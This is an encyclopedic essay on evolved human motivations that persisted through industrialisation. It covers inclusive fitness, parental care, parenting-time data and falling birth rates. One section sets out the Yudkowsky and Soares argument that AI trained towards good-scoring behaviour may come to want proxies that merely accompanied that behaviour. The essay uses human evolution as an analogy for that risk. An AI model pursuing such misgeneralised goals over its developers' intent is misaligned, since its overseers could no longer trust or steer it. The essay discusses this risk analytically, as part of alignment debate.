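# Evolved human motivations that stayed robust through industrial modernity

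## Evolved drives and the claim that evolved values drift

Evolved human motivations are inherited dispositions to want some things and avoid others. People want to eat, keep their children safe, be well regarded by their neighbours and get a fair share. Some of these dispositions, such as hunger, are far older than the human species, while others evolved among small bands of foragers. People who live in apartment blocks, shop in supermarkets and use contraception still have them. Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists study these dispositions to explain behaviour. They also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where some writers treat human history as the only available test of what happens to a mind's aims once it becomes powerful.

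A *drive* is an inherited disposition of this kind that certain cues trigger and learning shapes. Its *ancestral environment* is the range of conditions, mostly those of small foraging societies, in which selection shaped it. *Industrial modernity* means the conditions that have arisen since about 1800 with machine production, mass schooling, cities, modern medicine, large states and contraception.

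### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more copies become more common. Over many generations, bodies and brains come to look designed for leaving copies, although nobody designed them and the process involves no foresight.

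*Inclusive fitness* is an individual's success in passing on genes, both through its own offspring and through the effect of its help on relatives' offspring. A woman who feeds her sister's children, for example, can raise the number of copies of her own gene variants in the next generation, because those children carry some of them. The biologist William Hamilton worked out how to count both effects in 1964. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call the two parts direct and indirect fitness, and weight the second by relatedness, *r*, which is one half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins. Relatedness depends on the chance that a relative carries the same variant at the places where people differ. Humans also have about 95% of their genes in common with chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007),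 but that overlap doesn't count toward *r*.

Hamilton's rule follows. Helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes and *b* the number of extra offspring the relative has. Forgoing one child pays, in this currency, if a full sibling gains more than two by it, or a cousin more than eight. Wild and West get the rule from a regression:

*w* − *w̄* = β₀(*z*₀ − *z̄*) + β₁(*z*₁ − *z̄*) + ε

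The left side is an individual's reproductive success minus the population average. On the right, *z*₀ is the individual's own behaviour, *z*₁ is its social partner's, *z̄* is the average behaviour, and ε is noise. For a helpful act, β₀ equals −*c*, the effect on the helper, and β₁ equals *b*, the effect on the recipient. Weighting β₁ by relatedness gives −*c* + *rb*, and helping spreads only while that sum is positive.

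Inclusive fitness counts each offspring only once. A young bird may put off breeding to help at its parents' nest, and years later get help at its own. The extra chicks it raises with that help count toward its helpers' inclusive fitness, not its own, and counting them twice would make helping seem more beneficial than it is. Fromhage and Jennions, two critics of the concept, have argued that excluding the effects of help in this way removes too much, and have proposed a rival measure. Wild and West reply that it removes only the effects of an individual's particular social partners and leaves in the social conditions that the whole population shares. Conclusions about hunger and parental love don't depend on who is right.

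Wild and West stress that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximise their fitness (their italics). An organism can appear this way without aiming to maximise its fitness.

### Why hunger exists and what a hungry person wants

*The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* (2016) applies the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes of behaviour to eating. Proximate causes explain how a behaviour comes about in the moment. For eating, they include metabolism, cravings, the sight of food and what everyone else at the table is having. Ultimate causes explain why the behaviour exists. People seek out energy-rich food because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Both explanations can be true of the same meal, but a hungry person eats because they want the food, not because they want descendants.

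Selection produced people who want food for its own sake, rather than people who want fitness and eat as a means to it. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* explains this mostly by the order of events. Brains that learn from rewards existed millions of years before brains that reason about distant consequences. Early brains could not work out that sugar in autumn meant stored fat, a survived winter, a mate in spring and young in summer, but they could register that fruit tasted good, and in that environment this was enough. When general reasoning evolved, it was used to get more of the existing rewards. The concept of inclusive fitness dates only from the twentieth century, far too late to be anybody's inherited goal.

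Evolutionary psychologists describe people as "adaptation-executors, not fitness-maximizers". A commenter on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) traces the idea to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in the late 1980s. Earlier biologists had often modelled animals as if they were maximising fitness, mostly as a convenient simplification. To test the idea, Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to kill them now and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as much as those atoms can. Accepting would be close to the best thing they could ever do for their inclusive fitness, but hardly anybody would accept.

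### The parts of a drive

An evolved drive affects genetic success through several steps, and it can go wrong at any of them. The first is the *cue* that triggers the drive, such as a sweet taste or a baby's cry. The second is *appraisal*. According to the motivation theory that *Motivational Interdependence in Couple Relationships* (2022) sets out, a stimulus motivates a person only if they perceive it and link it with something rewarding, and people learn many of those links from childhood on. The smell of frying fish, for example, means dinner to one person and very little to another who grew up without it. Appraisal produces a *motive*, a desire for something in particular, which leads to *behaviour*, such as cooking. The last step, which happens outside the person's mind, is the *fitness effect*, the difference the behaviour makes to their genetic success.

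Most disputes about evolved values concern three levels: the motive (what people want), the behaviour (what they do about it) and the fitness effect. A drive is *robust* if it still responds to its usual kind of object and still guides costly behaviour in the new environment. Calling a drive robust means little without specifying which level is meant.

Couples who adopt a baby from strangers come to love the child through the same process as other parents. *Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring* (Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch, 2020) describes attachment as growing out of cues such as living together, familiarity and caring for the child. In the human past, those cues coincided with genetic relatedness often enough to stand in for it, and they still produce attachment when parent and child are unrelated. Pregnancy isn't necessary either. *Brain plasticity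 in pregnancy and the postpartum period* (2018) reports that the hormone oxytocin, caregiving and the brain's response to the child are linked in foster mothers much as they are in birth mothers.

Adopted children also receive care from the wider family. Tanskanen and colleagues used two European surveys, each with more than 27,000 pairs of a grandparent and an adult child, to compare how often grandparents looked after different kinds of grandchildren. Stepchildren got less care, but there was no difference between adopted and biological children, for grandmothers or for grandfathers. Some of that equality may reflect who gets to adopt, since agencies screen for committed parents with supportive relatives. American time-use diaries also show parents spending somewhat less time with an adopted child than with a biological one in the same household. Even so, adoptive families provide years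 of expensive care to children who don't carry their genes.

The love that leads people to adopt is still robust as a motive and as behaviour, but at the third level, fitness, adopting a stranger's baby brings no genetic benefit. In the small communities of the past, most adopted children would have been at least distant kin, so the same love brought some genetic benefit to the person who felt it.

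### A changed environment

A *mismatch* occurs when a drive that raised fitness in the ancestral environment lowers fitness or health in the present one. Anthropologists also speak of adaptive lag, which *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* (2015) defines as an organism adapting more slowly than its environment changes. Some mismatches do obvious damage, as when a taste for sugar leads to diabetes. Others hurt nobody. For example, a family with an adopted daughter has no reason to mind that raising her lowers the parents' genetic fitness.

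People have been altering the land around them for over 10,000 years, but Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, date the great acceleration to the late eighteenth century. About nine generations have passed since then, too few for selection to rebuild a complicated drive. Most of the world's population now lives in highly industrialised urban areas. According to *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025), human bodies evolved with an uncertain food supply, hard daily activity, dense exposure to microbes and dark nights, whereas people now live with ultra-processed food, chairs, sanitised rooms and electric light.

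The social contrasts are at least as large. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) summarises anthropological findings that a forager could not have fed a family without allies who shared the risk of a bad hunt, that infections killed a substantial share of infants, and that rates of assault and homicide were many times those of modern societies. A salaried worker in a large city can eat every day without allies, expects every child to grow up, and decides whether to have children.

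### The drift claim

The *drift claim* is that evolved values stop serving fitness when a species' capabilities transform its environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made one of the best-known statements of this claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote that human abilities generalised far enough to reach the Moon, but human motives did not come to aim at fitness, even though selection had optimised for nothing else. Yudkowsky stated the general lesson as follows: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

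The reason offered is that experience corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects aims. A hunter with false beliefs about where deer go comes home with nothing and has cause to revise them. An aim that matches fitness only under familiar conditions gets no comparable correction, because it gives good results until conditions change. Yudkowsky also stresses how late and how fast the break between aims and fitness came. He attributes it to advanced technology, including contraception, rather than to farming. The change was very quick by the standards of selection, and it came as people also began to reflect more on themselves and absorb far more from culture.

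In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) makes the same point with food and sex. Apes ate because they were hungry, and they could not have reasoned about how eating increased their fitness. Humans can, but they still don't eat in order to maximise fitness. They invent condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate their fitness instead.

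Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, begins with squirrels, which hoard nuts because they want to, without knowing about winter. It argues that human tastes are similarly "brittle proxies" for nutrition, and so for fitness, which worked while the tastiest food available was also nourishing. A note in the supplement concedes that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) highlights the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to AI. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well, and on this view the resulting system may want something that merely accompanied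 good behaviour during training.

"Drift" is a slightly misleading word here. In Soares's version, the ape and the modern diner feel the same hunger, but the link between that hunger and the number of descendants has changed. So the claim, read carefully, is about the third level and is compatible with motives that hardly change. The record of human drives can most directly test the looser reading, in which a species that gains power over its surroundings also stops caring about what it used to care about.

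Durable drives look like counterexamples to the claim that evolved values drift. Human capabilities have grown enormously since 1800, yet parents still love their children, relatives still favour each other, and people still mind being cheated. If new capabilities reliably changed values, these should have been among the first to change. Soares's answer is that caring about one's children was never the same as caring about their genes. Any assessment of that answer has to account for falling birth rates as well as parental love.

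### Evidence that a drive has held

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a drive is robust, and all of them concern motive and behaviour. A drive could therefore count as robust on all four even if a person who has it leaves no descendants.

1. It appears across cultures. Pick and colleagues asked 15,915 people in 42 countries about seven motives, status and care for kin among them. On caring for family, the average score in the first wave was 5.28 in Bolivia, 5.48 in Germany and 5.90 in China, on a scale that ends at seven. These were convenience samples from universities, local communities and paid online panels, with an average age of 24 in that wave, so they are thin evidence about the old and no evidence about foragers. For those one needs fieldwork.

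2. It persists over time. Historians can set wills, letters and household accounts from before 1800 beside later ones. The two waves of the survey by Pick and colleagues ran from 2016 to 2019 and through part of 2020, which is long enough to catch a pandemic and much too short to catch industrialisation.

3. It responds to the cues that its history predicts. This is probably the most telling of the four, because every society might teach a value without there being any inherited drive behind it. If shared life from infancy builds attachment, a child adopted as a baby should on average receive more devotion than a stepchild who arrives at twelve, whatever the law calls either of them. A purely taught norm of family duty gives no particular reason to expect that.

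4. People pay for it, in money, time, sleep or danger, when a cheaper course is open to them. Almost anyone will agree that "caring for family members is important to me", which is an actual item on the questionnaire that Pick and colleagues used. Getting up at four in the morning, for the third night running, with a feverish two-year-old is better evidence.

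## Parental care and what modern parents give each child

Human children take an unusually long time to support themselves. A chimpanzee can gather as much food as it eats from about the age of five. People reach that point between 15 and 22, according to the corrected version of *Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2021), a review of what people want from their social lives. In a foraging band, a child therefore ate more than it brought back for well over a decade, so the motivation to care for children has to last that long. Mothers made up the difference with help from fathers, grandmothers, older children and other kin.

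### How care begins and what sustains it

Most of what biologists know about the start of parental care comes from rodents, because the experiments involve putting hormones into particular parts of the brain or disabling genes. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* (Feller, McGinity and Cafferty, 2025) reviews this work. During a rat's pregnancy, oestrogen and progesterone rise gradually, then fall sharply at birth. These hormones act on the medial preoptic area, a small brain region vital for caregiving, and the new mother starts retrieving, licking and huddling over her pups straight away. Michael Numan and colleagues implanted a form of oestrogen in this region in females that had never given birth. Those females began to mother pups sooner than others that received cholesterol there instead.

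Hormones seem to matter much less once care is under way. If experimenters remove a rat's ovaries within a day of the birth, she licks and grooms her pups less, but if they wait two or three days, she carries on mothering. Numan has suggested that by then the pups have become rewarding in themselves, so the brain's dopamine reward system can keep her responsive without hormonal help. Female rats that have never had a litter also start to care for pups, though more gradually, if they live in close quarters with them. Experimenters can bring male rats to do the same, though males show no such care in the wild. Feller and colleagues report that in fathers and other carers, smell, touch and the young one's social responses may trigger the brain changes that pregnancy triggers in mothers.

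The evidence from humans is weaker. *Maternal brain alterations based on neurotransmitter and hormone receptor distributions* (2026) followed women for six months after birth, and the timing looks similar. Brain volume correlated with oestradiol, the main form of oestrogen, only at six weeks, and with the mothers' own ratings of attachment only at twelve weeks and later. These correlations were in different parts of the brain, and some were positive and others negative, so they are weak support at best.

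A baby's appearance and crying also act as cues to adults. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described features such as big eyes and a large forehead, and Ko and colleagues cite evidence that adults respond to them with a recognisable facial expression. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* reports that in adults without children, brain responses to infant cries differed from responses to adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds. That alone doesn't show an instinct to care, since babies and adults sound different and any decent auditory system should distinguish them.

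Mothers' responses to a cry are better evidence. In *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, Bornstein and colleagues (2017) analysed the behaviour of 684 new mothers in 11 countries. According to the University of Trento, the mothers most often picked the baby up, held it and talked to it soothingly, across countries with very different cultural models. Scans of other mothers in the United States, China and Italy showed a common pattern of brain activity in response to crying. Women without children responded differently, although that comparison rests on about a dozen Italians. Perhaps everyone notices a cry, but looking after a baby changes how people respond to it.

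Months of feeding, carrying and comforting a baby then turn a parent's readiness to respond to babies into attachment to that baby. By the time the child is two, the parent's care no longer depends on the hormones of birth or on hearing a cry, and the parent worries about the child even while it is asleep in another room.

### The price of care

*Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (Trivers, 1972) defines *parental investment* as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving, and so of reproducing, while reducing the parent's ability to invest in others. Trivers measures the size of an investment by that reduction, not by the energy the parent spends or the benefit to the offspring. A bird that drives a predator from its nest may use very little energy, but the investment is large if the bird runs a high risk of dying. Courtship and fights over mates don't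 count, because they do nothing for the survival of the young that result.

If a parent invests a total of *I* in a season and has *n* young, each gets *I*/*n* on average. Past some point, extra care for one child must bring smaller and smaller gains, or parents would never do better by having several. So selection should favour giving a child a little more care only while that care adds more to the child's prospects than it takes from those of its siblings, including siblings not yet born. The amount of care selection favours depends on how likely the child is to survive, how much food there is and who else will help.

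In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that human mothers evolved to respond to their circumstances, especially to how much help they could expect, and that devotion to a newborn was never automatic. In the worst conditions, some mothers abandoned or killed their infants. On this view, a mother who withholds care in a famine can have the same inherited disposition as one who gives up her career for a child.

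Paternal care also needs explaining, since Ko and colleagues estimate that fathers invest in their offspring in fewer than 5% of mammal species. Trivers argued that females are more committed to further care than males because they invest more at the start, in the egg. Sear, writing on who invests in children, cites a warning from the biologists Hanna Kokko and Michael Jennions that arguments of this type have logical flaws. One problem is that past investment can't be recovered, so only the future returns on care should matter. Trivers's definition of investment doesn't depend on his argument about the egg.

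Trivers's definition of parental investment fits modern families awkwardly. An evening spent helping a child with fractions uses time that a parent could give to another child. But where nearly every child survives, that help may not increase the number of grandchildren. If it doesn't, it isn't parental investment in Trivers's sense, though it is still parental care in both motive and behaviour.

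### Time and money since the 1960s

*Educational Gradients in Parents’ Child-Care Time Across Countries, 1965–2012* (Dotti Sani and Treas, 2016) used diaries in which 68,532 mothers and 53,739 fathers wrote down, in their own words, everything they did in a day. All had at least one child under 13 at home and lived in Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, the United Kingdom or the United States. Child care meant feeding, washing, putting to bed, giving medicine, reading, playing, helping with homework and supervising.

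Dotti Sani and Treas then fitted a statistical model that held constant the parent's age, employment and partnership, the number of children, the age of the youngest and whether the day fell on a weekend. It gives these predictions, in minutes a day:

| | 1965 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mother | 54 | 104 |
| Mother with higher education | about 50 | 123 |
| Mother with less education | about 50 | 94 |
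| Average father | 16 | 59 |
| Father with higher education | 18 | 74 |
| Father with less education | 15 | 50 |

(The averages come from a slightly different version of the model, which is why the 1965 figures for mothers don't quite match.)

The time mothers spent on child care nearly doubled, and the time fathers spent more than tripled. Smaller families can't account for this, because the model compares parents with the same number of children. Mothers didn't have more time to spare either, since far more of them had paid jobs by the end of the period. The figures are less exact than they look. Only France, Slovenia and the United States have diaries from 1965, and only the United States has any from 2012, so the ends of the trend are extrapolated for most countries.

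Highly educated parents did no less child care than other parents in any country studied, even though they lose more pay for each hour at home and can more easily afford to hire someone. It is less certain that the gap between education groups widened. It did in the pooled data, but the result was no longer statistically significant once Dotti Sani and Treas let each country have its own trend.

France was the exception to the general rise. French mothers' child-care time fell over the period, while fathers' rose. But the French diaries in the study stop in 1998–99. Champagne, Pailhé and Solaz (2015), in *Le temps domestique et parental des hommes et des femmes*, used three national surveys and a somewhat different definition of parental time. They found that mothers spent 82 minutes a day in both 1985 and 1998, then 95 in 2010, while fathers' time rose from 22 minutes to 28 and then 41.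 So French mothers seem to have joined the trend late.

Newer American figures show a similar trend, at least for fathers. In 2025, women living with a child under six spent 2.8 hours a day on child care as their main activity and men spent 1.7 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The American Institute for Boys and Men's *The gender convergence restarts, led by dads* (2026) compares couples before and after the pandemic. After it, fathers of children under six did about 3.6 more hours of unpaid work at home each week, half of it active child care. Fathers with degrees also cut their paid work by six hours a week. Remote work explains little of the change among fathers as a whole.

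The Institute for Family Studies' *American Dads Rock* estimates that married parents of young children in the United States now average about 63 hours a week of paid and unpaid work combined, up from 58 in 1965. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of American parents with full-time jobs said they found it difficult to balance work and family.

Parents have increased their spending on each child as well as their time. The sociologists Sabino Kornrich and Frank Furstenberg studied American household spending from 1972 to 2007 and found that spending per child rose, with the largest increases among the rich. Much of the growth was in spending on young children and on children who were already adults, the ages when families pay for nurseries and universities.

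None of these figures measures the total care a child receives. In foraging societies, siblings, grandparents and neighbours provide much of it. According to USC Dornsife, fathers today contribute more than even the most hands-on hunter-gatherer father because they have fewer people to share the work with. Some of the care modern parents have added may therefore replace what others used to provide. Even so, parents now do more of the work themselves and have continued to do it.

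### What people report wanting

Diaries record behaviour, but the largest body of evidence on motives comes from a questionnaire with 66 statements, six for each of eleven motives. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement about children is "Providing for my children is important to me", and one about finding a mate is "I am interested in finding a new romantic/sexual partner."

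Ko and colleagues had spent years studying sexual attraction when they noticed that the people filling in their questionnaires cared far more about family. When 3,214 adults ranked ten goals, finding a partner ranked last by a wide margin. These adults were interested in life coaching and had an average age of 47, and most were women who already had a partner or children. So the researchers looked at other groups, including 7,296 people in 27 countries with an average age of 24. In every country, people gave caring for kin more importance than seeking mates.

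The measure of the gap, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Across the 27 countries, *d* was 1.62 for care of family in general and, among parents, 1.67 for care of their own children. The gap was still 1.03 among single people, so it exists not only because people with partners aren't looking for one. Women scored higher than men on caring for family, but that difference was much smaller, at 0.32.

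The survey of 42 countries by Pick and colleagues produced similar results. In its first wave, caring for family averaged 5.66 and seeking a mate 3.41, and in 2020 the averages were 5.70 and 3.23. Keeping an existing partner scored as high as caring for family. All 27 countries reappear in the first wave of this larger survey and the research teams overlap, so it isn't independent confirmation. The results for parents in single countries can also be very unreliable. In 2020, ten or fewer parents answered in Singapore and ten or fewer in Turkey, and the average score for caring about one's own children was 1.00 in Singapore, the lowest possible, and 7.00 in Turkey, the highest.

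A more general worry is that people say they love their families because they know they ought to. Ko and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous, that the pattern held when people ranked goals instead of rating statements, and that people don't generally hide an interest in sex. They also found that people rated family and mate seeking about equally relevant to pleasure, whereas respondents who were simply praising family would probably have rated it higher. They concede that people can be trusted to know what occupies them from day to day, but not the ultimate reasons for their goals. That seems right, and knowing what occupies people is enough to support a claim about motives. The time diaries are more convincing evidence of how much parents will sacrifice.

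### Whether parental love is a modern invention

All of this evidence is recent, and some historians have argued that parental affection is recent too. The usual starting point is Philippe Ariès's *Centuries of Childhood*, published in French in 1960, which argued that medieval Europeans had no idea of childhood as a separate stage of life with its own needs. Painters gave children the bodies of small adults, and children joined adult work and games early. Ariès also suggested that parents couldn't let themselves become too attached to infants who were so likely to die. In the 1970s, Edward Shorter and Lawrence Stone went further and described parents before the eighteenth century as largely indifferent to small children.

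Ariès himself warned against confusing the idea of childhood with affection for children, and much of the dispute comes from ignoring that warning. A society with no nurseries, children's books or theory of child development can still be full of parents who are frantic when a child has a fever.

In *Forgotten Children* (1983), Linda Pollock tested the claim that parental love appeared in the eighteenth century by reading several hundred British and American diaries and autobiographies from 1500 to 1900. Pollock found little or no difference between the earlier and later diarists. Parents across the four centuries recorded worry over illness, pleasure in a child's first words and grief at a death. People who kept diaries were literate and mostly comfortable, however, so the study provides little evidence about the poor.

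Nancy Scheper-Hughes's *Death Without Weeping* (1992) presents the hardest challenge to the idea that parental love is universal. It describes mothers in a shantytown in north-east Brazil, where a great many infants died, who held back from babies they judged too weak to live, fed them less and didn't cry when they died. Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, anthropologists who also worked in the region, objected that mothers went to great lengths to find treatment for sick children. They attributed the lack of crying to a local belief that a mother's tears would wet the wings of the dead infant, now an angel, and keep it from flying to heaven.

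Even if Scheper-Hughes was right about the neglect, two of her own observations count against the idea that these mothers lacked the drive. She once took in a starving boy whose mother had given up on him and nursed him back to health, and mother and son later became devoted to each other. When she returned years later, clean water, basic medical care and income support had cut infant deaths, and mothers now expected each baby to live and no longer held back in the same way. The change took a few decades, far too fast for genetic evolution. Hrdy's account would predict this change if the disposition stayed the same and babies' odds of survival improved.

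Ideas about childhood changed a great deal, and so did the amount of time and money that parents could safely commit to an infant, but there is no good evidence that parents' attachment to their children is new.

### Love or competition for schooling

If attachment is old, it can't by itself explain why child-care time doubled in half a century. In their 2019 book *Love, Money, and Parenting*, the economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti explain the rise by incentives. They argue that parents have more reason to push their children where educated people earn far more than everyone else and schools and universities are highly selective, and can relax where incomes are more equal, as in Sweden. By their account, American parenting became more intensive from the 1980s on because inequality grew and a place at a good university became more valuable.

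Some of the diary evidence fits this. French mothers with a child under three spent about three hours a day on child care in 1985, 1998 and 2010, with no significant change. Among mothers whose children were all three or older, the time rose from 53 minutes a day to 74. The increase therefore came at the ages when children can be taught and taken to lessons. An educated parent is also likely to know more about what schools reward.

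Other findings fit less well. French fathers in families with a child under three nearly doubled their child care time, from 42 minutes to 78, and care at that age, such as changing nappies, is hard to explain as preparation for exams. Mothers in Denmark, one of the most equal countries in the world, also increased their child care, at nearly the same pace among those with more and less schooling. Dotti Sani and Treas report that the American rise goes back to the earliest surveys, in the 1960s, before inequality began to climb. However, they had too few surveys to model changes of pace, so the rise could have sped up later without their detecting it.

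Dotti Sani and Treas prefer a cultural explanation. Educated parents were the first to adopt a new ideal of intensive parenting, partly because they knew the research on child development and partly because it set them apart from other classes. If they valued the ideal only as a mark of class, we would expect them to drop it once everyone else had copied it, but they haven't. They may instead be making more effort to keep their children ahead.

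The competitive explanation probably accounts for a fair share of the increase, especially in what parents do with older children. It depends on parental love, because Doepke and Zilibotti assume that parents care how their children's lives turn out. Without that concern, a higher return to university would give a father no more reason to help his daughter with her maths homework than to help a neighbour's child. Some parents no doubt want the school place for their own standing, which is a different motive. Most act out of care for the child, and schooling has changed what that care requires.

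### Adopted children and pets

Adoptive parents grow attached to a child slowly, through contact. This process doesn't depend on shared genes, so they can love a child they know isn't biologically theirs.

People also respond to a baby's cues in other species. Puppies and kittens have large eyes and rounded heads, whimper, and like to be held. Unlike children, they stay dependent for life. A dog always needs somebody to feed it, let it out and take it to the vet. Owners talk to dogs in the sing-song voice people use with babies, get up at night when they are ill, and sometimes spend thousands on an operation for an animal that will live another three years. Judged by the time and money owners give up, this is real care, even though it does nothing for their genes.

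Breeders have made some of the cues stronger. Pugs and French bulldogs were bred for flat faces, high foreheads and big forward-facing eyes, and many have trouble breathing as a result. Strangers feel much more tenderness toward a pug than they would toward a wolf. But a pug probably isn't a *supernormal stimulus*, the biologists' term for an artificial object that triggers a drive more strongly than the natural object does, because few people would save a pug before a baby.

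## Why people with the same drives now have fewer children

Most parents in rich countries have fewer children than parents did in the 1960s and give each child more time and money. Demographers measure births with the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at today's birth rate for each age. Without migration, a rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population steady. The 0.1 above two makes up for early deaths and the slight surplus of boys at birth.

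The world's fertility rate was above five children per woman in the 1960s, according to the Economics Observatory, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity has probably now fallen below replacement for the first time, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They put replacement for the whole world at about 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries. The UN's central projection has the world falling below replacement two decades from now, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, and the two economists warn that the error in the statistics may be larger than that, according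 to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*.

National fertility rates vary widely. In UN estimates for 2026 listed by the bank MUFG (2026), Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is the only one of the twenty largest economies above 2.1. Indonesia is at 2.08, India at 1.93 and South Korea, the lowest, at 0.76. At South Korea's rate, a hundred women would have 76 children, about 37 of them girls. *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Union's rate fell to 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its records began in 2001. The American birth rate is also the lowest on record, although women over 30 are having more children (Mann, *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, 2026).

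### Women's choices and men's reliability

In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), the economic historian Claudia Goldin attributes much of the decline to women's greater control over their own lives. She argues that births often fell after women gained education, better jobs and reproductive rights. How far they fell depended on men. A woman can have children and keep her career if the father does his share at home, but she can't be sure beforehand that he will. Men gain more than women from the old division of labour, so they have less reason to give it up.

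Goldin's model makes this exact. A job that requires a degree pays *ŵ*, and a job that doesn't pays *w*. A child is worth *K* to any woman, in the same units. If a graduate has a child with a reliable father, she keeps the higher wage, and if he turns out to be unreliable, she drops to the lower one. A fraction *p* of men are reliable, and she learns which kind she has only after the birth. On average, then, having a child gives her

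*pŵ* + (1 − *p*)*w* + *K*,

and not having one gives her *ŵ*. She has a child only if *K* is greater than (1 − *p*)(*ŵ* − *w*), the pay she can expect to lose.

Suppose the wage gap is 10 and a child is worth 4. If 70% of men are reliable, the expected loss is 3 and every female graduate has a child. If half are reliable, the loss is 5 and none of them does, even though they value a child just as much. In this model births can also fall simply because more women get degrees, again with no change in how much anyone wants children.

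The model is deliberately crude, since it allows each woman at most one child and treats all graduates alike. A bigger problem is that it places the fall in births among educated women, whereas Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who studied 236 countries since 1950, found the fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They think none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. Goldin suggests that women's autonomy has also grown in India, Brazil and Mexico. She may be right, but a different model is needed to explain the fall in births among women there who never expected a graduate's salary.

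Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy. Third children matter because, if one woman in five has no children, the others must average more than 2.6 each for the average across all women to reach the replacement level of 2.1. A society where most mothers stop at two will therefore shrink.

### More children or more for each child

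The trade-off between the number of children and the investment in each helps explain why parents stop at two. Economists call it the quantity–quality trade-off, where "quality" includes a child's health, schooling and later earnings.

Parents with 12 units of time and money to spend on raising children can have two children and give each 6, or have four and give each 3. If 3 units are now enough for a child to survive, all the children live in both families. If children from both families then have the same number of children each, the parents of four will have twice as many descendants as the parents of two, though those descendants will be poorer.

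In a harsher environment, having two children can result in more of them reaching adulthood than having four. Suppose that 40% of children who get 3 units survive to adulthood, and 90% of those who get 6. Four children with 3 units each then yield 1.6 adults on average, and two with 6 each yield 1.8. Parents who care how each child fares, and who hold back from having another when they can't provide for it, do better genetically in the harsh environment and worse in the safe one, even though their feelings can be the same in both.

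Modern conditions have also made each child more expensive. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, children once offset some of their cost by working, and relatives helped to raise them. As societies modernise, children stop producing food or income, relatives move apart, and skilled jobs require longer schooling. Falling death rates also encourage parents to invest in each child, since they can be more confident that the child will live to benefit.

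Evidence suggests that large families once had a genetic disadvantage, at least for the poor. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow families over three generations. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to a mother's long-term reproductive success, because fewer of her children survived to have children of their own. Landowning families did not show this decline.

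### Four generations in Sweden

Some evolutionary theorists have suggested that having fewer children now could lead to more great-grandchildren later, if wealthy parents have wealthy children and wealth eventually helps a family line grow. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. Their main analysis covered 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Hospital and census records provided the size and social class of the families they were born into, and Swedish registers identified their descendants up to 2009.

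People from small families did better socially. Those who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families of seven or more (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores). Their family income as adults was 0.21 standard deviations higher. They were also much more likely to go to university, a difference of 0.96 on the same scale. These comparisons adjust for factors including the parents' class, the mother's age and marital status, and birth weight. Class mattered even more than family size, with corresponding gaps of 0.41, 0.77 and 1.41 between children of senior white-collar workers and children of unskilled manual workers.

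Growing up in a small family helped children most when their parents were already well off. One explanation Goodman and colleagues discuss is that the state pays for basic schooling however many siblings a child has, whereas siblings must share the family budget for private tuition.

The advantages lasted for generations but faded. Original family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren. Percentages this small are normal for a single influence on something as complicated as education, but they mean that a great-grandparent's family size barely helps predict any particular person's education.

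There was no matching gain in descendants. Smaller families did not produce grandchildren or great-grandchildren who were more likely to survive or marry, or who had more children. Goodman and colleagues also found that the more children people born in 1915–1929 had themselves, the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had. The relationship was almost a straight line, with no levelling off even in the largest families. If moderate family sizes had left the most descendants, the line would have bent downwards at the top.

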